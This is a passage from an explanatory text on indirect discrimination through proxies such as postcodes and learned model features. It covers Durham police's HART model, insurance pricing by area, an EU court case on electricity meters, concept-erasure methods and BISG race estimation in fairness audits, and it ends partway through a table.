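*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that Durham built HART, a random forest, from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 predictors, most of them about the person's criminal history. Each forecast was decided by 509 votes. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a WIRED UK article from early 2018, gives the example of a 24-year-old man, later convicted of murder, who received 414 votes for high risk, 87 for moderate and 8 for low.

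Two of the 34 predictors were codes for where the person lived. One was the first four characters of the postcode, which cover a whole town or a large part of one. The campaign group Big Brother Watch revealed in *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the other came from Mosaic. The Mosaic types at the time included Asian Heritage, Disconnected Youth and Low Income Workers.

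Durham gave HART each person's age and gender directly but left out race, so the model was attribute-blind for ethnicity but not for age or sex. A Mosaic type that suggested someone was young added little information, because the model already had the person's age.

### Which code Durham removed, and when

In a September 2017 draft of their paper, Oswald and colleagues wrote that Durham aimed to remove one of the two postcode predictors when it updated the model, but they didn't say which. The WIRED UK article identified it as the four-character code and reported that the force was removing it, though Durham had not answered the magazine's questions.

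Big Brother Watch published its findings about Mosaic on 6 April 2018. Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks later, as Big Brother Watch learned after a long freedom of information dispute. The evidence for this removal is firmer than for the removal of the other code because it came from the force itself. Durham probably removed both codes within a few months of each other, but it may have removed only Mosaic. The campaigners credit their own investigation, which is plausible given the timing, although Durham was already planning to give up one of the codes.

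*FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, an article by the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials, reports that HART assessed 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, some of them more than once. The article criticises Experian's Mosaic profiles but doesn't mention that Durham stopped using them in 2018. The total therefore includes anyone HART first assessed after April 2018, whose forecasts were made without Mosaic.

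Fair Trials gives a total of 22,265 assessments, of which 12,262 were moderate risk, 7,111 low and 3,292 high. These add up to 22,665, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, but about 15% of assessments were high risk using either total.

Sources also disagree about when Durham stopped using HART. The figures from Fair Trials run to 2021, while Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, gives September 2020 as the end date. In both, Durham's stated reason is the cost of constantly updating the model to meet ethical and legal standards.

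### How accurate the forecasts were

Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which Durham had used to build it. The forecasts were right 62.8% of the time, down from an estimated 68.5% when Durham built the model. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, they were right 52.7% of the time, down from an estimated 72.6%. Oswald and colleagues call this an independent validation. The data were independent, but Urwin led the project at Durham, and Urwin's thesis supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes of Cambridge, had helped to build the model.

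Barnes later compared HART with custody officers, using people Durham's officers brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. According to Thompson, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. This version of the model almost certainly still included Mosaic.

HART was right 53.8% of the time, which is much better than random guessing. It chose among three outcomes, so a random guess would be right a third of the time, however common each outcome was. Fair Trials described 53.8% as "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin", but a coin flip has only two outcomes. As with the guesses about London pupils' ethnicity, a stricter comparison is with always naming the most common outcome, though Thompson doesn't report the figures needed to make it.

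Thompson also writes that HART correctly predicted 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, and that officers correctly predicted 81.2%. These figures are hard to believe as stated, because Oswald and colleagues found that officers avoided high-risk forecasts and chose "moderate" 61.4% of the time. The percentages may instead be the share of all suspects whom HART and the officers correctly sorted into "high risk" or "not high risk", a sorting that is easy to get right when serious offences are uncommon.

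Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas Durham set up the model specifically to avoid forecasting low risk for someone who would go on to commit a serious offence. Urwin puts the rate of that error at 2%. This setup meant that HART wrongly labelled more people high risk. Those people lost their chance of Checkpoint if the officer followed the forecast, so an audit for ethnic bias would need to compare the rate of false high-risk forecasts between ethnic groups.

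### What the HART case proves about ethnicity

Few people in Durham could have had the Asian Heritage code. In the 2011 census, about 1% of County Durham's half a million residents were Asian (including Chinese), and the share in Darlington was somewhat higher. If the people HART assessed had the same ethnic make-up as the county, about 120 of the 12,200 would have been Asian. Fewer would have lived in an Asian Heritage street, because a small, scattered minority forms few neighbourhoods of its own.

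A random forest also gains little from a category that rarely occurs. Mosaic probably affected more forecasts through types such as Disconnected Youth and Families with Needs, which describe poorer people of all ethnicities. The descriptions that campaigners found most offensive, such as "heavy TV viewers", would have had no effect on the forecasts, since the model used only each type's code.

There seems to be no published test of HART by ethnicity. Urwin's tables and charts list the 25 most common postcodes among people with high-risk forecasts and compare the three risk groups by age, gender, criminal record and police intelligence reports, but not by ethnicity. The results that Thompson reports from the later study don't compare the groups by ethnicity either. Durham could probably have done such a test, because English police forces routinely record the ethnicity of people they arrest.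 It wouldn't have needed outside statistics like those that auditors obtained in the Dutch student-finance case.

Durham police refused to publish HART's code but offered to show the algorithm, the personal data and the custody records to a regulator of algorithms. That access would have been enough to audit the forecasts properly, but not their consequences. Officers could overrule HART, and they agreed with it only 55.5% of the time. Urwin told MPs in 2017 that officers went against the forecasts, but couldn't say how often. The force hasn't released figures on how many people it diverted to Checkpoint or charged after an assessment.

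Postcodes could also create a feedback loop. In a passage quoted by Big Brother Watch, Oswald and colleagues describe how police might target the areas with the highest forecasts, make more arrests there, and then train the next version of the model on those arrests. This argument applies more directly to software that decides where to send patrols than to HART, which advised on people already in custody. But a weaker version applies even without targeting, because HART learned from new arrests. If officers already watched some areas more closely, residents of those areas would look more likely to reoffend than people elsewhere who behaved the same way.

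A British police force put Mosaic, a commercial neighbourhood code with an explicitly ethnic category, into HART, a model that informed decisions about prosecution. This doesn't prove that the model treated South Asian suspects worse than others, or that Mosaic changed anyone's forecast. To find out, someone would have had to run the same people through the model with and without the code.

### Insurance prices in minority areas

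Insurance is easier to study from outside because anyone can ask for a quote. *Discriminatory pricing* (2022), by the British charity Citizens Advice, found that among some 18,000 people who came to the charity for help with debt, people of colour paid about £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of differences in cars, driving records or age.

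The charity then collected several hundred quotes for invented customers. Customers with the same postcode got similar prices whatever ethnicity their names suggested, but prices were at least £280 higher in areas where most residents were people of colour. Crime, road accidents and deprivation didn't fully account for the difference. The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers don't use ethnicity to set prices, which is consistent with the similar quotes for different names in the same postcode.

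*Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Consumer Federation of America, made a similar comparison in the United States on a far larger scale, using 216,151 test quotes for home insurance from 32,978 ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, with an average credit score and a 20-year-old house that would cost $350,000 to replace, so only the location varied. The researchers labelled each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group, so a "Black" ZIP code could be less than half Black.

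Before the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, the average annual premium was $3,184 in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra cost in Black ZIP codes | Extra cost in Hispanic ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% ($500) | 30% ($950) |
| State | 12% ($382) | 9% ($287) |
| State and environmental risk | 15% ($478) | 14% ($446) |
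| State, environmental risk, age and density of housing, frequency and cost of claims | 10% ($318) | 11% ($350) |

Most of the Hispanic gap disappears in the second row, because many Hispanic neighbourhoods are in Florida and Texas, where storms make insurance expensive for everyone. Adding environmental risk widens the gaps again. Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that white homeowners are more exposed to hazards that ordinary policies cover, while Hispanic homeowners are more exposed to those the policies exclude, such as flooding.

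Without adjustment for local risk, the gaps vary widely between states. Premiums in Black ZIP codes were 74% higher than in white ones in Michigan and 57% higher in Pennsylvania, but 32% lower in North Carolina. Premiums in Hispanic ZIP codes were 58% higher in Florida and 6% lower in Texas. A single national figure does not show this variation, and the lower premiums in some states make it unlikely that insurers everywhere simply charge more where minorities live.

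Pennsylvania's figure attracted local attention. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Homeowners in Black neighborhoods are paying more for insurance* (2026) calls the city "a troubling example" and opens with the example of a Lyft driver insuring a house in Homewood, a mostly Black neighbourhood. One person's bill can't show how large the gap is. The statewide 57% isn't a good measure for Pittsburgh either, because Pennsylvania's Black ZIP codes are mostly in its big cities, while its white ones include many rural areas. Comparing Homewood with a white neighbourhood in Pittsburgh that has similar housing would be more informative.

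A Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study of three states, including Pennsylvania, also found higher prices in communities of colour. It measured the premium per $1,000 of cover, which tends to be higher for cheap houses because some of an insurer's costs are the same for every policy. *Redlined* avoids this problem by comparing premiums for the same house everywhere.

Insurers reply that location predicts claims. Fire can spread faster where houses are close together, older homes cost more to insure, and, according to the industry, price differences reflect what insurers pay out in each area. Adding housing and claims to the adjustment narrows both gaps in the table, which supports part of this argument, but gaps of 10% and 11% remain.

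The weight the remaining difference deserves depends on how well the researchers measured risk. If their claims data are only a rough guide to the losses insurers expect, some real differences in risk will look like an effect of race, as differences in income do when an auditor relies on a neighbourhood deprivation score. Differences in competition or running costs could also contribute to the remaining difference. The Consumer Federation, which campaigns for tighter rules on insurers, says the result raises concerns about racial bias but does not claim to have proved it.

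The insurers' argument also has a problem, because the test house is 20 years old in every area. If an area has high claims because its other houses have old wiring, the owner of the newer house pays for the neighbours' risk. An insurer that knows the age of the house but still charges for the average house nearby is making an ecological inference, even if the area's average is accurate.

A price gap between areas can differ from the price gap between ethnic groups. In the invented insurer's example, residents of the area paid £15 more than people elsewhere, but members of the ethnic group paid only £7.50 more on average than non-members, because many members lived elsewhere and some non-members lived in the area. Test quotes reveal the gap between areas. To calculate the gap between groups, an auditor has to know or estimate policyholders' ethnicity, as the statistical audit of 34 Illinois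 insurers attempted to do.

Cornelissen and colleagues believe the gap between groups is larger than their figures show, because they used the same test customer everywhere and real customers differ. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average, and earlier research they cite found that homeowners with low scores paid 99% more than those with high scores. The quotes also come from prices that insurers file with state regulators, so they can't show how agents treat customers. In 2025, Maryland's insurance regulator examined Erie Insurance and found that it had used undisclosed incentives to discourage agents from selling policies in mostly Black communities, particularly in Baltimore.

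Banning one type of area code doesn't necessarily stop insurers from pricing by location. Michigan passed a law in 2019 against setting car insurance prices by ZIP code, but insurers could still divide the state into territories of their own. The Markup (2024), an American news organisation, and its partner Outlier Media asked an insurance agent to compare quotes for three Black women in Detroit. One of them would have paid just under $1,800 a year if she had moved to a mostly white suburb 13 miles away, substantially less than at her own address. The driver was the same in both quotes, so the difference in price came from the address. Three drivers are too few to measure the gap across the state, and a different address can also mean different rates of theft and accidents.

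### Electricity meters in a Roma district

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the leading European judgment on discrimination by area, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the height of electricity meters in Gizdova mahala, a district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa where most residents are Roma. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company had put all the district's meters on concrete poles, six to seven metres up, to stop people from tampering with them and connecting to the network illegally. Elsewhere it put meters at about 1.7 metres, usually on or near the customer's property.

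Customers in the district couldn't read their meters to check their bills. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop there, complained of discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, although she was not Roma.

The Court decided that she could rely on the law despite this. If a company treats a district badly because most of its residents are Roma, the other residents suffer the same treatment for the same reason. Likewise, the 80 non-members in the invented insurer's area pay a surcharge because of their neighbours. Since January 2024, Britain's Equality Act has had a similar rule for indirect discrimination, which allows a claim by someone who lacks the protected characteristic but suffers substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it.

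The Court also explained that treatment by area counts as direct discrimination if the company introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The district doesn't have to be entirely Roma. The Court accepted a much looser fit between area and group than the one between pension age and sex in *James v Eastleigh* because it was asking about the company's reasons, not whether the two categories matched exactly.

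The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but listed evidence that could point to direct discrimination. The company had used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had said that Roma people did most of the tampering, which suggested that it was relying on a stereotype, and it had offered no proof of the tampering, saying that everybody knew about it. It had also put every customer's meter out of reach, even if the customer had never tampered with one, and left the meters there for years. Once a complainant establishes facts like these, the company must prove that it had another reason.

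If the reason turned out not to be ethnic, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud and keeping the network safe are legitimate aims, but the company would have to show that it couldn't achieve them in a less harmful way. The Court pointed out that other electricity companies had managed without raising the meters. It also considered the practice offensive and stigmatising.

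Very little of this required access to the company's data. Anyone could see how high the meters were, and because the company treated the whole district alike, nobody had to work out which customers were Roma. Observers couldn't see the company's reason, but its own statements provided much of the evidence for it. An energy supplier that let a model choose districts from payment records and past losses might never make such statements. A complainant could still compare the districts and argue that the practice was indirect discrimination, but would find it harder to show that ethnicity was the reason for the choice.

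### Advertising audiences without demographic inputs

Researchers had an unusual chance to compare two versions of a deployed Facebook system, one with demographic inputs and one without. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool lets an advertiser upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. After civil rights groups sued over discriminatory advertising, Facebook agreed in 2019 to change the tool for adverts about housing, jobs and credit. The modified version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored attributes such as age, gender and ZIP code. Both versions remained available.

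In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues uploaded lists of people whose demographics they knew to Facebook's Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences, and compared the audiences that the two tools produced. When a list was mostly men, the new audience was too, and Special Ad Audiences, which doesn't use gender as an input, reproduced the imbalance almost as strongly as Lookalike Audiences. The same was true of age. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of an audience, so the evidence on race is less direct.

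The theory predicts this when an omitted attribute would help a model with its task. If everyone on the list is a man, being a man strongly predicts resemblance to the list, and Facebook can still tell men from women by the pages they like and the things they click on.

The researchers could reach a firm conclusion without seeing Facebook's code because they controlled the list and Facebook reported the age and gender of the people who saw the adverts. They couldn't tell which data the tool used in place of gender, or whether any step amounted to an estimate of gender. Their most one-sided lists were more extreme than most employers would upload, although a list of current engineers or nurses could come close. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to withdraw Special Ad Audiences.

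The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, has been looking at a LinkedIn tool that lets employers choose the characteristics of the people who should see a job advert. *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, the ODI's announcement of a talk by Claire Lesko, the regulator's head of AI compliance, describes this work. The regulator is concerned that neutral-looking choices such as current employer, education or group membership can act as proxies for protected characteristics. For example, an employer that shows an advert only to people who work at certain engineering firms will reach mostly men without selecting by sex.

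The announcement warns that such systems can steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. It describes a risk of indirect discrimination but gives no measurements of who saw which adverts on LinkedIn. A list of targeting options shows that an employer could exclude most women this way, but not how many employers do so or how much it affects who gets hired.

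The Commission has made recommendations to platforms, and the ODI lists transparency, ways to report problems and fairness testing among the issues the LinkedIn case raises. Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of discrimination, because a woman who never sees an advert usually doesn't know it existed. Even if she finds out, she can't tell whether the employer's choices excluded her or the platform showed her something else. LinkedIn has the delivery records needed to compare these explanations, though it would also need to know or estimate the users' sex.

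## How far a learned feature resembles a postcode

A model trained on customer records converts each customer into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces a decision. A learned feature is a pattern in those numbers that formed during training, such as the number that distinguished most women from most men in the hypothetical X-ray model. A postcode type can similarly indicate a person's ethnicity through correlation, without a record of it, but learned features and postcode types differ in most other respects.

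| | Postcode type | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| How it carries an attribute | Correlation, without a record of the attribute | The same |
| Why it exists | Its makers designed it to describe people | It helped the model predict its target |
| How finely it separates people | Everyone with the code gets the same guess | Neighbours can get different guesses |
| How to find out what it reveals | Look up the code and compare it with the census | Search the representation using people whose group is on record |
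| How to remove it | Delete a column | Erase the attribute from the whole representation |
| How it changes | It ages with its data | It can change whenever the company retrains the model |

### Purpose, precision and inspection

Acorn's customers pay for categories that correlate with age or income. Training a network does not aim to produce such correlations. A network that learns to predict repayment and one that learns to imitate prejudiced loan officers can develop different features from the same records. A feature also doesn't have to be a single number. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports that gender in a set of word representations was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions, each a different weighted sum of the numbers in a representation.

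The local mix of residents limits how accurately a postcode can predict who belongs to a group. If 60% of an area's residents belong to the group, a company that knows only the area can't be right about more than 60% of them. Suppose the company also knows surnames, and one resident's surname is ten times as common among members as among non-members. The odds that this resident is a member rise from 1.5 to 15, which is a probability of 94%. If the next-door neighbour's surname is ten times as common among non-members, the neighbour's probability of membership is 13%. A model that receives both inputs can learn to distinguish the two neighbours without anyone programming the calculation.

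American voter records, which can include race, show how much a person's neighbourhood can distort estimates of their race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested a standard method that estimates race from surname and neighbourhood. In North Carolina, it misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest, probably because most people in rich areas are white. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that using a language model instead roughly halved this effect of neighbourhood income in three southern states.

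More inputs don't guarantee such an improvement, as Cheng and colleagues found with medical records. Mosaic 8 can also give some neighbours different codes, because it codes households.

Anyone with access to a classification can check its codes against census figures. They usually can't check how the makers produced the codes, because most of the methods are unpublished and outsiders can't reproduce the results, as Gray points out in *Predictive Geodemographics*. To examine a learned feature, an auditor needs access to the model's internal state and a set of people whose ethnicity is on record. A company that has never recorded ethnicity has no such set.

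A code goes out of date along with its data, but users can find out which edition it comes from, and it means the same thing to every company that buys that edition. A lender, by contrast, might retrain its model monthly. Because training usually starts from random numbers, the same information can end up in a different part of the representation each time, so a probe fitted to January's model may fail on February's.

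### Deleting a column and erasing an attribute

Durham Constabulary could stop using Mosaic by removing one column from its custody tool. The deleted column could no longer affect the output, but any other column that carries the same attribute would remain. Erasure is more ambitious because it tries to remove the attribute itself, whichever inputs it came from. It also requires data on the attribute, which deletion does not.

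Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation h. The classifier multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the next step subtracts the part of h that the classifier relied on:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

If a person's representation h is (2, 1) and the classifier's weights w are (1, 1), then w·h is 3 and w·w is 2, so the new representation is h − (3/2)w = (0.5, −0.5). The weighted sum is now zero for this person and everyone else, so this classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. A different set of weights may still predict the group, so INLP trains a new classifier on the altered data and repeats the subtraction until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

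Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their procedure on representations of words with male or female associations. Beforehand, a linear classifier told the two groups of words apart every time. Afterwards, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Each round also removes a dimension that may have held useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing just the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, in a single step, protected similarly well against linear classifiers and disturbed the remaining data less.

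*LEACE* (2023) proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about group membership from a representation if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give to the group's average. If the averages are identical, the classifier's error is lowest when it gives everyone the same score.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the data as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. It then removes the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. In symbols,

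r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

where m is the overall average, W does the whitening, P picks out the direction to remove and W⁺ reverses the whitening. When there are two groups, each person moves along the line between the groups' averages, by an amount that depends on how strongly their data point to one group.

Suppose the representation is a single number that is 0 for every non-member, −2 for half the members and +2 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and a logistic regression can't use the number to predict membership. But the rule "member if the number is more than 1 away from zero" classifies everyone correctly. If the groups are the same size, even the cutoff "member if above 1" is right 75% of the time. The theorem covers linear classifiers trained with the usual (convex) measures of error, not every rule someone could apply.

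Erasure can also remove all the information in an input. The invented insurer's only input was whether a customer lived in a certain area. With one column, equalising the groups' averages requires giving everyone the same value, so everyone pays £105 and the insurer also loses the real £5 difference in local costs. LEACE can preserve useful information only if the representation has other dimensions to hold it.

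### What classifiers recover after erasure

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on photographs of celebrities, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier's AUC was exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, the linear classifier's AUC was about 0.54 to 0.55, and a neural network's was 0.86 to 0.90. A company that reports a linear classifier performing at chance on the data it used to fit LEACE is therefore reporting a result that the theorem guarantees.

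Researchers have also tried to block nonlinear classifiers, a problem that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described as largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods on language-model representations of online biographies and tweets. The best still left gender or race predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. It brought the accuracy of these predictions close to chance, but made the representations less useful for other tasks.

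Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, removed gender while losing less of the other information. They train one network to compress the representation and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any remaining dependence on gender. On the biographies, classifiers could then predict gender about 56% of the time, roughly the chance rate, but could still pick the correct profession from 28 options 74% of the time. With Obliviator, at the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% to 61%.

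Simai and colleagues also proved that erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect, the compressed version is fully independent of gender, and everything else worth keeping was already independent of gender. They call the last assumption idealised. It would describe ethnicity in Britain poorly, because ethnicity there is related to housing, income and neighbourhood. Where the proof doesn't apply, an accuracy near chance shows only that the classifiers the researchers tried failed. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

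### When the attribute is related to the outcome

In the example of the invented lender, 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay. If a credit score in both groups averages 10 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would not, group A averages 8 and group B averages 7. Linear erasure makes the group averages equal. If the average gap between people who would repay and people who would not is still 10 points in each group, group B must now average one point higher than group A among people with the same outcome. Anyone who later learns who repaid can use that difference as evidence of ethnicity.

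He and colleagues prove in general that when an attribute and an outcome are related, no linear score that still predicts the outcome can have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same outcome. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could be unpredictable across a whole dataset of professionals but predictable among the nurses.

He and colleagues measured the effect in hospital X-rays. The outcome was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs for the original representations, LEACE, and a variant that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without pneumothorax.

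| | Original | After LEACE | After erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse at its medical task and still left the tube fairly easy to detect. The variant leaves the overall correlation between tubes and pneumothorax in place, which recovered most of the lost accuracy without making the tube noticeably easier to detect.

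A lender would face the same choice. LEACE has the right target if the lender wants equal average scores for each ethnic group. To get equal scores among people who would repay, the lender should instead erase ethnicity within each outcome, which requires data on both ethnicity and repayment. He and colleagues recommend using nonlinear classifiers to test for leaks within each outcome, because a test on the whole population can miss them.

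### Language models that have learned what places are like

A postcode type is normally an input to a model, while a learned feature is something the model forms from its inputs. The distinction is less clear with a language model. Its training text describes many places, so it can learn associations between places and their residents, like those in Experian's Mosaic classification, and apply them to an address in a cover letter or a complaint. The company using the model then has no Mosaic column to delete. It could remove the address, but the writer may also mention a school, a mosque or a bus route that allows similar inferences.

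*GeoLLM* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and other early models, after some extra training, could estimate income, wealth and education for places around the world. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave small open models the start of a sentence about a statistic for a named place, then fitted a linear formula to estimate the statistic from each model's internal state. For less common statistics, the formula was usually more accurate than the model's written answer, and a few dozen places with known figures were usually enough to fit it. A model's written answers about an area are therefore a poor test of what it encodes.

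The data included 374 British districts, with about 180,000 residents on average. Postcodes are far smaller, so the result doesn't show that a model can tell one British street from the next. But the first half of a postcode usually narrows an address down to one or two districts, which may be enough to suggest a level of income.

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in four American cities, with or without stating the buyer's race. In all four cities, at least one model steered Black and white buyers towards areas with more residents of their own race, and the same happened to Hispanic buyers in three. The effect varied by city and model, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been replaced by newer ones. The experiment tested whether race affected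 the choice of place, whereas a lender's model starts from place, but the language models couldn't have produced this pattern without some association between ZIP codes and race.

By contrast, a ZIP code alone changed Gemini's advice in Wong's triage test, and the gap appeared for obscure codes as well as famous ones. Wong did not test postcodes outside the United States.

Other indirect cues may work similarly. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) replaced a loan applicant's stated race with the university they attended, either Brigham Young or Howard, a historically Black university. The university activated the same layers of the language model as stated race did. This suggests the model uses the university partly as information about race. But each layer also processes many other things, so the overlap is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the model's internal state and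 checks whether its decision changes.

What a language model has learned about a neighbourhood may also be wrong. *The silicon gaze*, an audit of ChatGPT using 20.3 million queries, found systematic biases in how it represents places, from countries down to neighbourhoods. A Mosaic description at least starts from data about residents, whereas a language model also learns an area's reputation. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two. It asks models how safe it is to walk alone at night in parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, giving the coordinates either alone or with the neighbourhood's name. If the name changes the rating, the model is responding to more than the location.

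### The case for and against the comparison

The best argument for the comparison is that some postcode types already are learned features. CACI uses deep learning to compress its data before clustering, so an Acorn type is a named region of a learned representation. The name doesn't affect what the type reveals, as with Experian's renaming of Asian Heritage, and an unnamed pattern inside a lender's model can reveal as much. A complaint of indirect discrimination doesn't depend on whether the disadvantage came from a purchased code or from a feature the lender's own model learned. If a company can discriminate through postcodes without recording ethnicity, it can also do so through a learned feature.

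The comparison is much less useful as a guide to testing and repair. An engineer can test whether a postcode type matters by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the decisions. Someone who looks for a learned feature in the same way will expect one item with a fixed meaning, and may stop after removing a single direction. That would have left most of the gender information in Ravfogel and colleagues' word representations.

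Comparing a learned feature to a postcode can also make the feature seem less serious than it is. Postcodes are usually criticised for being wrong about so many individuals. A model that can separate neighbours avoids some of those errors, but identifying a group's members more accurately also means it can disadvantage them more precisely. A feature that is right about 94% of people is more like the ethnicity field that the company left out than like a postcode.

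## Audits that estimate the missing attribute, and how they err

A model given people's surnames and areas can learn to distinguish the ethnicity of two neighbours. An auditor who has a company's customer list but no record of ethnicity can estimate it in the same way, as American regulators have done for more than a decade. The auditor then relies on the same proxies that are suspected of enabling discrimination. The method works only if names and addresses reveal something about race, which is also the condition for using them to discriminate by race.

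The auditor's task is easier than the company's in one respect. A lender's wrong guess affects a particular customer, but an auditor needs only the difference between two groups' averages. Individual errors would therefore do no harm to the audit if they cancelled out, but they often don't.

Much of the demand for such audits comes from American law, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from recording it, except for mortgages. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, trace a series of enforcement cases based on estimated race back to 2013, when federal authorities ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over its pricing of car loans. Critics doubted that guesses about borrowers' race could support penalties that large, and Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science" in a report.

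### How BISG works

That method was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers had developed to study racial differences in care. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from US census figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of residents in each small area.

Let r stand for race, s for surname and g for area. Under the rules of conditional probability,

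P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The denominator is the same for every race, so it only scales the results to add up to 1. The difficult term is P(g | r, s). For a Black person called Jackson, it is the share of all Black Jacksons who live in that person's area, which the census doesn't publish. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all Black people who live there:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

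In the invented town from the earlier ecological fallacy example, one area code contains 3,000 of a group's 10,000 members (30%) and 2,000 of the 90,000 non-members (2.2%). Suppose 40% of the people in town with a certain surname are members. For someone with that surname who lives in that area, the calculation is as follows.

| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname, P(r \| s) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
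| Share of the group who live inside the code, P(g \| r) | 0.30 | 0.022 |
| Product | 0.120 | 0.013 |
| Probability (product divided by the sum of both products) | 90% | 10% |

The surname alone gives a 40% chance that a person belongs to the group and the area alone gives 60%, but together they give 90%. For someone with the same surname who lives elsewhere in the town, the chance is 32%.

Replacing P(g | r, s) with P(g | r) assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption can fail because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. If most of the members with this surname came from one extended family on the other side of town, and only 3% of them lived inside the code, the correct probability would be 47%, but BISG would still return 90%. Broad racial categories cause a similar problem. The census counts most people called Patel or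 Nguyen as Asian, but Indian and Vietnamese Americans don't live in the same places.

A common variant, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), also multiplies by P(f | r), the share of each racial group with a given first name. This adds the assumption that, within each group, first name is unrelated to surname and area.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, point out that the census itself introduces errors. It often undercounts minorities, and its surname tables leave out names shared by fewer than 100 people, many of which belong to minority families. Few other countries publish such tables, so a British auditor can't simply copy the method.

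### From probabilities to a disparity

BISG gives the auditor a probability for each customer. To compare approval rates, the auditor can label everyone with their likeliest group, or count each person fractionally, so that someone with a 60% chance of membership counts as 0.6 of a member and 0.4 of a non-member. In the fractional method, the estimated approval rate for members is

Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

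where pᵢ is person i's probability of membership and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved them and 0 if it didn't.

Both methods can go wrong even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 200 loan applicants share a surname. Of the 100 who live in Northside, 60 are members of the group, and BISG gives each applicant there a 60% probability of membership. Of the 100 in Southside, 10 are members, and BISG gives each applicant there a 10% probability. The table shows how many percentage points lower the approval rate is for members than for non-members at three imaginary lenders.

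| Whom the lender approves | Real gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of members and 80% of non-members, in both areas | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| 50% of everyone in Northside and 80% of everyone in Southside | 16.5 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
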